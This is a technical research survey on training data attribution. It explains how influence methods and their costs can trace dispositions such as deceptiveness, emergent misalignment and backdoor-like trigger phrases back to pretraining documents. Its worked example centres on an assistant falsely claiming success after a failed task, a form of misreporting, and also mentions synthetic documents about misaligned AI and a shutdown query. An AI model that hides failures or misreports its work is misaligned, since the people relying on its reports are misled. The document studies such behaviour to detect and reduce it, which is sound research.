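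*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) used this idea to trace errors in generated text. It explains that the subtraction matters more for text than for a two-label classifier. Making one of two labels more likely always makes the other less likely, but a document can make an error more likely without making the correct version less likely, because a sentence has many alternatives. The method compares each error with the closest correct version, which people can write by editing the model's output.

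Sindlinger and colleagues tested when the second half of the pair is necessary. For facts and two of their four grammatical patterns, ranking documents by the correct sentence alone gave nearly the same result as the contrast. The contrast was essential for the other two, reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself", not "herself") and words such as "anymore" that need a negation. A deceptive answer and an honest one can also share nearly all their words, so leaving out the contrast would be risky.

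The subtraction cancels only what the two answers share. If the honest answers are longer or more hesitant, the query will partly measure length or hesitation. A contrast is also weak evidence about a disposition if the model would almost never give either answer.

### Answers weighted by a judge

Another query targets the measured disposition directly. Suppose a judge gives every possible answer a score s(a) for deceptiveness. The model's average score on a prompt is

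R = Σ p(a | x) s(a)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. If the judge gives only zeros and ones, R is the rate of deceptive answers. The scores don't depend on the model's parameters, but the probabilities do. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so

∇R = Σ p(a | x) s(a) ∇ log p(a | x)

This is an average over the model's own answers, so a sample of n answers is enough to estimate it:

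q = −(1/n) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) ∇ log p(aᵢ | x)

Here s̄ is the average score of the sampled answers to that prompt. If four answers score 9, 7, 3 and 1, their weights are 4, 2, −2 and −4. Subtracting s̄ reduces noise. It leaves the expected direction unchanged because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, which makes the gradients of log p average to zero over the model's own answers. This doesn't hold if the answers come from a different model.

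In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) built such a query from ten answers to each of 44 questions. They centered the scores to cancel what all the answers had in common, such as being in English or giving advice.

If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, their weights are zero and the prompt adds nothing to the query. The query still reflects anything that varies with the scores, so if deceptive answers tend to be longer, it partly reflects length.

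The judge's mistakes also become part of the query, which is a particular problem when the purpose is to check value scores. If the same judge scores both the documents and the answers, and it mistakes bluntness for dishonesty, it would give blunt documents bad scores and also raise them in the influence ranking. The two rankings would then agree because of a shared mistake, so the documents and the answers need different judges.

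### A direction in the model's activations

The queries so far all depend on particular words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use the model's activations instead, which are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Researchers can often find a direction v along which these numbers differ between, for example, malicious and ordinary answers. If h(x) is the list of activations at one layer for a test example x, the query is

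q = −∇(v · h(x))

A document scores highly if training on it would push the activations further along v.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples. They fine-tuned two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed solutions to math problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by influence, removed those at the top or the bottom, retrained, and had a judge model score how "evil" or sycophantic the new model was.

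The activation query outperformed the ordinary loss-based query on all four datasets. In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The loss-based query traced this response to groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the activation query traced it to groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only about 0.4 on three of the datasets, although both used the same type of Hessian approximation.

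Kowal and colleagues found that training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could make a model substantially more "evil" than training on the full set. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1% to about 10%. But half of each full set was harmless, so any method that reliably picked out the harmful half would also have removed this dilution. The result shows that the ranking finds harmful examples, but it is weaker evidence that some harmful examples matter far more than others.

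Kowal and colleagues also simplify the formula to get two scores that take less compute. They leave out the Hessian, as gradient similarity does, and ignore how the parameters connect the two texts' activations. The simplified formula compares v with the change in activations that would lower the loss on the training example. Projection difference estimates this change by subtracting the activations for the model's own answer from those for the training answer. The vector filter skips the model's answer and computes only v · h for the training example.

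For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142 seconds and the full method took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to compute the Hessian. The two faster methods worked well when the training data resembled the test questions. On flawed math solutions, which look nothing like "evil" answers, the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

The vector filter did best in a test on real conversations between people and assistants. A model trained on the 5% of data the filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and its "evil" score was 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the other model. The vector can therefore be a good filter, but it measures what the model represents while reading a text and doesn't estimate what training on the text would change. Comparing it with a judge's value scores would only compare two ways of reading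 the same document, and wouldn't test the influence claim.

### From the assistant back to pretraining data

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, proposed a way to trace a fine-tuned model's predictions back to pretraining examples. Bao and colleagues adapted it to large language models, and their two-stage formula is

influence = qᵀ(H_post + αI)⁻¹ H_pre⁻¹ d

H_pre and H_post are the Hessians for pretraining and post-training, I is the identity matrix, and α measures how strongly fine-tuning keeps the parameters near their pretrained values.

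Ruis and colleagues use a simpler version for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They compute the document gradients d and the Hessian H_pre on the pretrained (base) model, then generate answers and compute the query gradients q on the instruct model. The score is qᵀH_pre⁻¹d, with no Hessian for post-training. They use the instruct model for queries because it follows instructions much better than the base model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, do the same with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, for a similar reason.

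If we leave out H_post, we assume that post-training preserves every shift in the pretrained parameters or shrinks them all by the same factor. In the two-parameter example, suppose α is 1 and the post-training curvature is 0 along the first parameter and 9 along the second. Post-training then preserves all of the shift in the first parameter but only a tenth of the shift in the second. Document A's score stays at 0.2 and document B's falls from 1 to 0.1, so A now ranks first.

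This matters most for the dispositions that post-training targets. If a developer trains an assistant hard for honesty, the loss will rise steeply when the weights move in directions that affect honesty. A deception query depends on those same directions, so the simpler formula could greatly overstate how much of a document's effect survives post-training.

Bao and colleagues checked a related assumption on two pairs of models, with about 560 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had changed the weights by no more than 8% of their overall size. This supports treating the fine-tuned model as close to the base model, but it doesn't show that post-training resists change equally in every direction. In a fact-tracing test on the smaller pair, the two-stage formula found the right sources more often than a formula using only the fine-tuned model, but the advantage nearly disappeared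 when they increased the damping.

Another option is to take both gradients from the base model, as Grosse and colleagues did. This avoids any assumption about post-training, but works only if the base model already shows the disposition. Tice and colleagues' models met this condition because they chose misaligned actions before any post-training. If a document ranks highly whether the query gradient comes from the base model or the post-trained one, its rank depends less on the assumption about post-training.

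### A query for one disposition

Suppose that the disposition is claiming success after a failure. An assistant has carried out a task, the record in its prompt shows that the task failed, and the user asks how it went. A specification could look like this, with the numbers depending on the budget:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | Average judge score for false claims of success |
| Prompts | 200 situations, such as software tests, travel bookings and bookkeeping, with varied wording and answer formats |
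| Split | 100 situations for building the query and 100 held out, with no situation in both groups |
| Answers | Ten per prompt, sampled from the assistant |
| Judge | A different model from the one that scored the documents, giving 0 for an honest report and 9 for a clearly false one |
| Main query | The judge-weighted gradient, averaged over the 100 prompts |
| Contrast query | Each false report minus a version with the fewest edits that make it true |
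| Control query | The mean gradient over truthful reports of tasks that did succeed |
| Models | Query gradients from the assistant, and document gradients and Hessian from the base model |

The control query helps identify documents that score highly only because they resemble status reports. A page that ranks near the top for both false and truthful claims of success probably has more to do with announcing success than with lying about it. The paired answers in the contrast query are nearly identical, so it shows whether the main result depends on length or wording.

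Researchers can build a second version of the main query from the held-out prompts and compare the two document rankings. If the rankings differ a lot, the query mostly reflects its particular prompts. Researchers can also use the held-out prompts to measure the disposition after retraining the model without the top-ranked documents. Paulo and colleagues built a query from half of their test questions and got results similar to those from a query built from all of them. But they evaluated the retrained models on the full set, which included the questions used to build the query, so a fully separate set would be a stricter test.

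Researchers should also settle the query specification before they look at the top-ranked documents. Otherwise, they could easily choose whichever reasonable query gives the ranking that best matches the value scores.

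## Checking the attribution method on documents whose role is known

An attribution method ranks documents for any query, whether or not the ranking is right. If the ranking disagrees with the value scores, those scores may be a poor guide to what the model learned, or the influence scores may be wrong. To tell which, researchers need to test the method on cases with a known answer. They can compare influence scores with the results of retraining, train the model for one more step on a top-ranked document, or remove a property from the training data and check whether the method finds the documents that had it.

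### Agreement with retraining

The linear datamodeling score measures how well influence scores predict the results of retraining. It comes from *TRAK* (2023), which also describes an attribution method of that name. The calculation for one query has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training documents, all of the same size. The benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a paper about a software library for attribution, use 50 subsets with half the data in each.
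2. Train a new model on each subset and measure the behavior.
3. Add up the influence scores of the documents in each subset. The total is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measured behavior, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose four documents have influence scores of 4, 1, 0 and −2. The six possible pairs have totals of 5, 4, 2, 1, −1 and −2. If retraining on each pair gives the same order except that the top two pairs swap places, the score is 0.94.

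Two models trained on the same subset can still behave differently, because their initial parameters and the order of their documents differ. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore defines the target as the expected behavior over many runs, and derives corrections for the noise. Standard statistics shows how much the noise matters. Say that the choice of subset contributes a variance of V to the measured behavior, and randomness in training contributes W. With k runs per subset, even a perfect set of predictions would have an ordinary correlation with the measurements of only

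√(V / (V + W/k))

If V and W are equal, this limit is 0.71 with one run per subset and 0.91 with five. So a low score can come from too few retraining runs as well as from a bad method.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) computed this score for several methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. EK-FAC scored 0.39, TrackStar 0.26, and a plain dot product of gradients 0.06. They also tested single documents by removing 50 examples, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024 and retraining with 50 pairs of matched random seeds, which averages out much of the noise. Scores from their own method, which compresses gradients heavily, had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, so even on this small model the order was only partly right.

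Training one of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models 50 times, each time on a random half of the data, would take about 500,000 GPU-hours. The results might also be hard to use, because random halves of a large corpus contain nearly the same mix of text. The models would probably differ very little in a disposition such as deceptiveness, and noise could easily hide the difference.

### One more training step

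Chang and colleagues call their extra training step on a retrieved passage a tail-patch. They average the resulting change in the answer's probability over the ten top-ranked passages. The method takes little enough compute to use on large models, and Li, Le and colleagues applied it to one with 70 billion parameters.

A tail-patch test can show that an attribution method returns irrelevant text. When Chang and colleagues ranked web passages by gradient dot products without scaling the gradients to length 1, long irrelevant passages often got the highest scores. Training on the top passages raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.04% on average, compared with 1.95% when they scaled the gradients.

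They also found that a method can do well on a small pool of candidates and fail on a large one. They scored each method by how near the top of its ranking a sentence stating the fact first appeared, where 1 means that such a sentence always came first. TRAK scored 0.401 with about 300 candidate sentences per fact. With 19.6 million candidates it scored 0.001, and training on its top sentences slightly lowered the probability of the right answer.

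Gradient methods have a built-in advantage on this test, because their scores also estimate the effect of a small change to the finished model. Researchers should also test the lowest-ranked documents, since a training step on those should make the behavior less likely.

### Removing a property from a second training run

Sindlinger and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether influence methods find the text that taught a model something specific. Their training documents were single sentences, and the test had four steps:

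1. Find the training sentences that have a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. Both start from the same parameters, but each reads its data in its own random order.
3. Keep the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Rank sentences by their influence on the full model, using contrast queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

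The models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 125 or 356 million parameters, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences for each pattern. The table shows results for the model trained on the most text. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Top ten with the pattern: gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
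|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question word order ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

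They ran the same test on facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For this they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities for the model trained on the openly licensed text, and at most 26% for the model trained on Wikipedia.

K-FAC was the most consistent method. It did best on all four patterns, while TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity was usually the weakest, although TrackStar did much worse on question word order.

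Keyword search found sentences with reflexive pronouns 100% of the time, because a word like "himself" is enough to identify them. It matched K-FAC on question word order and did worse than the best influence method on everything else. K-FAC also tended to retrieve sentences that shared words with the query. Of the reflexive sentences it retrieved for the largest model, 96% had the same pronoun as the query. If this carries over to dispositions, documents that show deception in different words from the query may rank too low for their effect on the model.

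K-FAC had the best top ten for reflexive pronouns, but its average scores didn't reliably separate reflexive sentences from other sentences. A researcher who compares the average influence of high-scoring and low-scoring documents could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who looks only at the top-ranked documents.

The full Wikipedia model knew 261 facts that the filtered model did not, but the filtered model knew 158 that the full model did not. Sindlinger and colleagues say some of the 158 arose because filtering removed competing answers: a model that hasn't seen sentences about Warsaw is more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance differences between the two runs probably explain others. If so, chance also explains some of the 261, and for those facts the filtered sentences may not be the ones the attribution method should find, which would affect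 the percentages above. Stricter definitions of "learned" didn't change the main conclusions.

The search for facts was also easier than a real one, because the researchers mixed all the filtered sentences about each fact into a fixed sample of 5 million others. A search of the full Wikipedia corpus would have included about 39 times as many other sentences. The filters for grammatical patterns made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for question word order found 62% of the true cases, and 62% of the sentences it flagged were true cases. All the results come from a single random seed.

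### Why indirect support is not simply error

When Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities in a fact, and 19% named both. The test counts a sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France as a miss for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. But such a sentence can still have influence, because text about Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a capital.

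The experiment's design also suggests that these sentences matter. Earlier research found that removing only the sentences that name both entities doesn't fully stop a model from learning a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also removed sentences that name only one of the entities, if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus. So the test counts some sentences as misses even though the researchers removed them to stop the model from learning the fact.

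Most of the grammatical misses were also somewhat relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but its pronoun does agree with "boy".

Other misses look like real errors. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling of gradients to length 1, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. Training on such a fragment or without it can show how much it contributed, which reading the top ten can't.

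Chang and colleagues' tail-patch results show that indirect support can have an effect. Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding statements of a fact, both in 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and in web text. Yet TrackStar's top Wikipedia sentences raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.52% for sentences already labelled as stating the fact.

A sentence could also rank low even though it taught the model a fact. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model learns very common facts early, so that sentences stating them have small gradients by the end of training, which would lower their rank.

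Ruis and colleagues found a similar division between facts and reasoning in two larger models. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 35-billion-parameter model. These percentages are not error rates, because the documents were only a sample of the pretraining data and may have lacked the best sources, and because the researchers chose questions so that each model got half of the factual ones wrong.

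For the mathematical questions, the answers almost never appeared in the top 500 documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. Many of the influential documents instead showed how to do the calculation, in words, formulas or code. A document's influence on one question about the slope of a line strongly predicted its influence on other slope questions, which is consistent with the model having learned a method rather than a list of answers.

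Ruis and colleagues also checked their method by retraining, though only on fine-tuning data. Removing the most influential examples lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy significantly more than removing the same number chosen at random or by gradient similarity. This supports using the loss on an answer as a stand-in for accuracy.

Dispositions may work in the same way. Web pages full of cheerful status messages could make an assistant more likely to claim success after a failure, although nothing in them would violate a rubric for honesty. If such pages rank near the top of the attribution results, researchers shouldn't dismiss them as errors until they have trained a model without them and found no change.

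### When influence methods missed harmful examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most negative results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and a varying number of harmless ones. They then gave the models harmful requests and checked whether the top-ranked training example for each response was harmful.

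When half the examples were harmful, three influence methods succeeded at least 92% of the time with Llama 2. When about 8% were harmful, they succeeded 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, worse than picking an example at random. With Mistral they succeeded 10% to 21% of the time. Comparing the models' activations, which needs no gradients, succeeded at least 96% of the time with both models. It was also better than the influence methods at matching answers to training examples of the same class and at finding examples with hidden trigger phrases.

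Li, Zhao and colleagues give three explanations: the methods approximate the inverse Hessian badly, fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence, and changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Later work supports part of the first explanation. One of their methods estimates the Hessian and another leaves it out, but the two gave almost identical results, so the estimate can't have added much. Li, Le and colleagues likewise found that plain gradient products predict retraining poorly, while EK-FAC predicts it much better.

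Li, Zhao and colleagues also argue that the Hessian of a large model has low rank, so damping makes its inverse close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix. This is true in most directions, but not in the few high-curvature ones, which the Hessian correction is meant to shrink.

A comparison of harmful and harmless fine-tuning has been used as evidence that parameters don't track behavior. Both moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the rate of successful attacks rose to 91% after harmful fine-tuning and stayed below 1% after harmless fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include the direction of the parameter change, which affects an influence score.

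Comparing activations keeps its advantage for finding similar examples, but not for predicting the effects of training. On GPT-2 small, this method had a linear datamodeling score of only 0.01. On a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, its top examples raised the probability of the query text by 0.14% in a tail-patch test, compared with 0.41% for plain gradient products. However, Li, Zhao and colleagues found that on two of their three classification datasets, models fine-tuned on examples chosen by activation similarity did better than models fine-tuned on examples chosen by influence.

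They assumed in their test that harmful examples must have the most influence on a harmful response. That is reasonable when 20 such examples are enough to undo a model's safety training, but for a pretraining corpus it is the claim that a check of value scores is supposed to test. The results still show that a method can look excellent when half the data is relevant and fail when relevant data is scarce.

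### Different seeds and different methods

Influence scores can differ between training runs that use the same data in a different order. *f-INE* (2025) found this for influence functions, TRAK and a method that adds up gradient products over several checkpoints. In one case, a training example scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared later. The paper proposes defining influence by comparing the distributions of results over many runs, instead of two single results.

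Mlodozeniec and colleagues take a similar approach and point out that a training example can change the distribution of results across training runs without changing the average. For example, a document might make the model much more deceptive in some runs and less deceptive in others. An average over runs would not show this, but the difference would matter to a developer who can train the model only once.

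A remedy that takes less compute is to average the scores from several models. *DsDm* (2024), a study of data selection, averaged TRAK scores over four 125-million-parameter language models trained independently on web text. The correlation between influence scores from different seeds also limits how well any value score can correlate with them. If scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.25, a value score that perfectly matched the average influence would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the scores from one run, and about 0.76 with the average over four runs. A researcher who skips this calculation could blame the value scores for noise in the influence scores.

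The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of seed. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods belonged to families that used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or word overlap. Rankings from different families had little in common. For instance, the correlation between rankings from gradient methods and those from text embeddings was negligible.

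Even among gradient methods, document rankings made with and without a Hessian correction had little correlation on average. A simple classifier could still often use one method's scores to predict which of two documents the other method would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that one gradient method can sometimes stand in for another, but they fitted the classifier separately for each query, and it could learn to reverse the order. Such a classifier can predict accurately only when the two rankings mostly agree or mostly reverse each other. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the order is reversed for some queries or models. In those cases, swapping one method for the other would reverse the result of a test of value scores.

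Two implementations of the same attribution method can find similar proportions of relevant text but produce largely different rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC in three ways, one of which simplified the query gradients to save memory. Its scores correlated with those from the other two at only 0.20 to 0.75, although the share of relevant sentences in its top ten was at most 6 percentage points below the best. They used just 16 queries per pattern, so these figures are rough.

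### A positive control for value scores

None of these experiments shows that a particular method will work for a particular disposition. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that specific sentences could plausibly teach, but a disposition may come from the combined effect of many documents. Before using a method to judge value scores, researchers should therefore plant documents with a known effect on the disposition and confirm that the method finds them.

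Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents would be a good starting point. Training on the documents about aligned AI made the model's misaligned choices much rarer, so a working method should give many of those documents a clearly negative influence on such choices. The documents about misaligned AI had a much larger effect when they were used late in training, so they could test whether a method accounts for timing.

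Finding documents that look like the query is not enough, because keyword search could do that. The control also needs documents that resemble the behavior without causing it, and documents that cause it without resembling it. For the example of an assistant that claims success after a failure, the planted groups could be:

| Planted documents | Expected effect on false claims of success | Where they should rank |
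|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which an assistant hides a failure | More common | Near the top |
| Job logs that report an error and then end with "completed successfully" | More common | Near the top |
| Conversations in which an assistant admits the failure | Less common | Near the bottom |
| News reports about companies that hid failures | Little change | Near the middle |

The expected effects are guesses until researchers train models with and without each group of documents, using several seeds, and compare how often the models make false claims. If the job logs turn out to have no effect, they belong near the middle of the ranking. A group can't serve as a positive example if its effect is no larger than the variation between seeds.

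The planted documents should be as rare as relevant documents would be in the real corpus, and the pool of other documents should be large. If a language model writes the planted text, the same model should write every group, or the method could separate the groups by style. Researchers should also run a query for an unrelated behavior. If the same documents rank near the top for that query too, the method is probably responding to their format or length.

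The control should use the same attribution method, query type and training stage as the comparison with value scores. Researchers should decide beforehand how many planted documents must appear near the top and bottom of the ranking, and how far the method must outperform keyword search. Using a small model keeps the compute manageable. For example, reproducing all of Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours.

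Large planted effects are easier to find than the small effects of ordinary web pages. Researchers can plant each group of documents in several sizes and note the smallest effect the method recovers. For smaller effects, a disagreement between influence and value scores is not evidence against the value scores.

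## What it costs to attribute a pretraining corpus, and how to sample one

Influence scores for a corpus require a gradient for every document, and computing these gradients takes most of the compute. This is the same work as training without the parameter updates, so scoring a corpus takes about as much compute as training the model on it once. It often takes more, because attribution needs a separate gradient for each document instead of the batch total used in training.

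Researchers also have to fit the Hessian approximation and, if they want to reuse the gradients, store them. Matlin and colleagues itemized the resources needed for their June 2026 study of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Step | GPU-hours | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Classify over a billion documents by topic and format | 10,000 | New corpus |
| Compute gradients for 5.68 million sampled documents | 20,000 | New model or new sample |
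| Build TrackStar's correction matrices from 100,000 documents | 192 | New model or new kind of query |
| Compute query gradients for six benchmarks | 20 | New query |
| Trial runs | 1,500 | |
| Check the results by unlearning, and evaluate | 6,600 | New check |

The dot products between documents and queries ran on CPUs. Once the document gradients were stored, each additional query took only a few GPU-hours. The Hessian approximation took about 1% as much compute as the gradients. For a small model, it can take more than the gradients do. Li and colleagues spent one hour on gradients for GPT-2 small and five hours on the Hessian approximation in their most accurate setting.

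### Measured rates

*IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses influence scores to make a model less toxic. Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and EK-FAC took 145 hours on one H100, a data-center GPU. Larger batches and half-precision arithmetic made this about 2.5 times faster. Switching to a 160-million-parameter proxy model, which computes influence scores in place of the larger model, brought the time down to 7.5 hours.

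The table compares these rates with others, some of which come from dividing a published total by the number of tokens. The GPUs were not all of the same type.

| Task | Model size | GPU-hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Value scoring with a classifier (Minder and colleagues) | Small classifier | 0.5 |
| Ordinary training (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 36 |
| EK-FAC with faster arithmetic (Coalson and colleagues) | 160 million | 7.5 |
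| EK-FAC (Coalson and colleagues) | 1 billion | 145 |
| Compressed gradients (Li and colleagues) | 7 billion | At least 30 |
| TrackStar gradients (Matlin and colleagues) | 7 billion | 1,900 |

The rates in the last two rows differ about 60-fold for models of the same size. The lower rate is close to that of ordinary training, so attribution can run on close to the compute it needs in theory. Matlin and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on these GPUs and probably explains part of the difference. Because the implementation can matter more than model size, a team should time its own code on a few thousand documents before it sets a budget.

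### Storing gradients or computing them again

Chang and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for each of their 365 million web passages. With 65,536 numbers per gradient and four bytes per number, the collection would fill about 96 terabytes.

Storage limits both the accuracy and the speed of attribution. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues raised the linear datamodeling score of LoGRA, a method that stores projected gradients in full, from 0.14 to 0.31 by keeping 16 times as many numbers per document. Reading the stored gradients from disk took 96% of the time needed to answer a batch of queries.

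LoRIF takes advantage of the redundancy in each layer's gradient matrix. If random projection has reduced one layer's gradient to a 256 by 256 matrix, LoRIF approximates it as the product of a column and a row of 256 numbers each, so it stores 512 numbers instead of 65,536. It also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix, because the full matrix would not fit in memory at large projection sizes.

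Storing each gradient as one column and one row loses a lot of detail. For OLMo 3, this captured only 31% to 39% of each gradient's squared size. But the space saved allows a much larger projection, and Li and colleagues found that the larger projection improved accuracy more than storing each gradient precisely. They tested the methods on 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo 3, with 1,000 queries, and measured accuracy with a tail-patch test.

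| Method | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds | 0.55% |
| LoRIF, same projection | 81 GiB | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| LoRIF, larger projection | 647 GiB | 470 seconds | 0.99% |

At the same size per document, the 1.26 billion documents in OLMo 3's pretraining corpus would need about 1,000 terabytes of storage with LoGRA and 50 with the smaller version of LoRIF. Li and colleagues ran their large tests on fine-tuning data, so LoRIF's accuracy on web pages is still unknown. LoRIF also doesn't reduce the largest part of the compute, which is calculating the gradients. That took 68 hours on one GPU with either method.

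The alternative is to store no gradients and recompute them for each batch of queries. EK-FAC works this way, and on GPT-2 small it had the best datamodeling score, 0.39. It took 20 hours for a batch of 487 queries, compared with under five minutes for the most accurate version of LoRIF, which scored 0.34. Recomputing may still be the better choice for checking value scores if researchers settle their queries in advance, because they can then score every document against all of them in one pass and discard the gradients. Storing gradients is worth the space when researchers expect to add queries later.

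### Scaling up to six trillion tokens

OLMo 3's training mix has about 6 trillion tokens. At the rates of Coalson and colleagues, scoring all of it would take about 870,000 H100 hours with the 1-billion-parameter model and 45,000 with the 160-million-parameter proxy, assuming compute time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Chang and colleagues note that every part of TrackStar scales this way, but nobody has tested the assumption at 6 trillion tokens. Coalson and colleagues do not yet consider their method practical for commercial models trained on trillions of tokens.

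For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives at least 180,000 GPU-hours at Li and colleagues' rate and 11 million at Matlin and colleagues' rate.

Removing duplicates would leave fewer documents to score. The OLMo 3 mix repeats its better documents, so its 3.87 billion entries contain only 1.26 billion different documents. Web pages and PDFs make up 87% of these different documents and contain about 2.1 trillion tokens. Scoring each web page and PDF once with the 160-million-parameter proxy would take about 16,000 GPU-hours. The number of copies still matters after scoring, because deleting a document from the mix removes all its copies.

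At the rate Minder and colleagues achieved, a classifier would take about 3,000 GPU-hours to assign value scores to 6 trillion tokens, a fifteenth of the GPU-hours needed for influence scores from the small proxy. A developer can therefore value-score the whole corpus but may be able to attribute only a sample.

Retraining is the other natural comparison. One of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so 45,000 GPU-hours would be enough to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. Comparing the two models would test the selection claim for one filter, but not the influence claim.

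In small studies, retraining can use more compute than attribution. Coalson and colleagues used about 1,400 GPU-hours, roughly 74% of it to train models and 12% to compute influence scores and choose tokens. Their corpus had a billion tokens, and each training run went through it four times. A compute budget for testing value scores should therefore set aside ample GPU-hours for the retraining tests that confirm the influence scores.

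### When a smaller model can stand in

Coalson and colleagues tested proxies by using one model to choose toxic tokens and training another model to avoid them. The models ranged from 160 million to about 1 billion parameters. The choice of proxy changed the resulting model's toxicity by at most 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the method reduced toxicity by more than 0.4. Larger proxies were not consistently better.

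That is good evidence for toxicity, but it compares the finished models rather than the document rankings. Two proxies could choose different text and still produce equally nontoxic models. Toxicity is also a favorable case, because small models readily produce it and particular words often identify it. All these models used the same tokenizer, and in the main experiments they trained on the same text.

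For more abstract behavior, a small proxy can fail badly. Attribution on Grosse and colleagues' smallest model mostly matched the wording of the shutdown query, so comparing value scores against it would mainly have tested whether the scores track vocabulary. A proxy is a reasonable choice only if it shows the disposition being studied, was trained on the same data, and lets attribution find the planted documents in the positive control.

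Researchers can also check a proxy by scoring a few thousand documents with both models. Ten thousand documents of the OLMo 3 sample's average length contain about 18 million tokens, so even at the slowest rate in the table, a 7-billion-parameter model could score them in 35 GPU-hours. The check should include extra documents from the top and bottom of the proxy's ranking. The correlation across all documents isn't enough, because most documents have little influence and the comparison with value scores depends heavily on the extremes.

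### The OLMo 3 study

In a large sampled study, Matlin and colleagues asked which parts of the pretraining corpus support social reasoning and which support scientific reasoning and factual knowledge. They removed duplicates, then used two classifiers to assign each web page and PDF one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. This gave 576 bins, such as questions and answers about social life.

The bin for academic writing on science and technology has 44 million documents, while the one for documentation about social life has 436. A random sample of the whole corpus would have left 426 bins with fewer than 10,000 documents. Matlin and colleagues instead drew 10,000 documents from each bin, except for 17 smaller bins, which they included in full. The sample had 5,678,621 documents and 10.5 billion tokens.

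They computed TrackStar scores for four sets of multiple-choice questions: SocialIQA for social reasoning, ARC-Challenge for scientific reasoning, and the social science and STEM parts of MMLU for knowledge. They considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them within each bin. Averaging 10,000 documents cuts independent errors by a factor of 100, but it doesn't remove errors shared by a whole bin, such as a tendency for one format to score highly on every query.

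SocialIQA stood out because its 576 bin averages had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other test. The most influential format was customer support for SocialIQA and technical documentation for the other three tests. Someone choosing data for social reasoning would be unlikely to start with SocialIQA's top bin, customer support about literature, which mostly consists of short, conversational questions and answers about book clubs.

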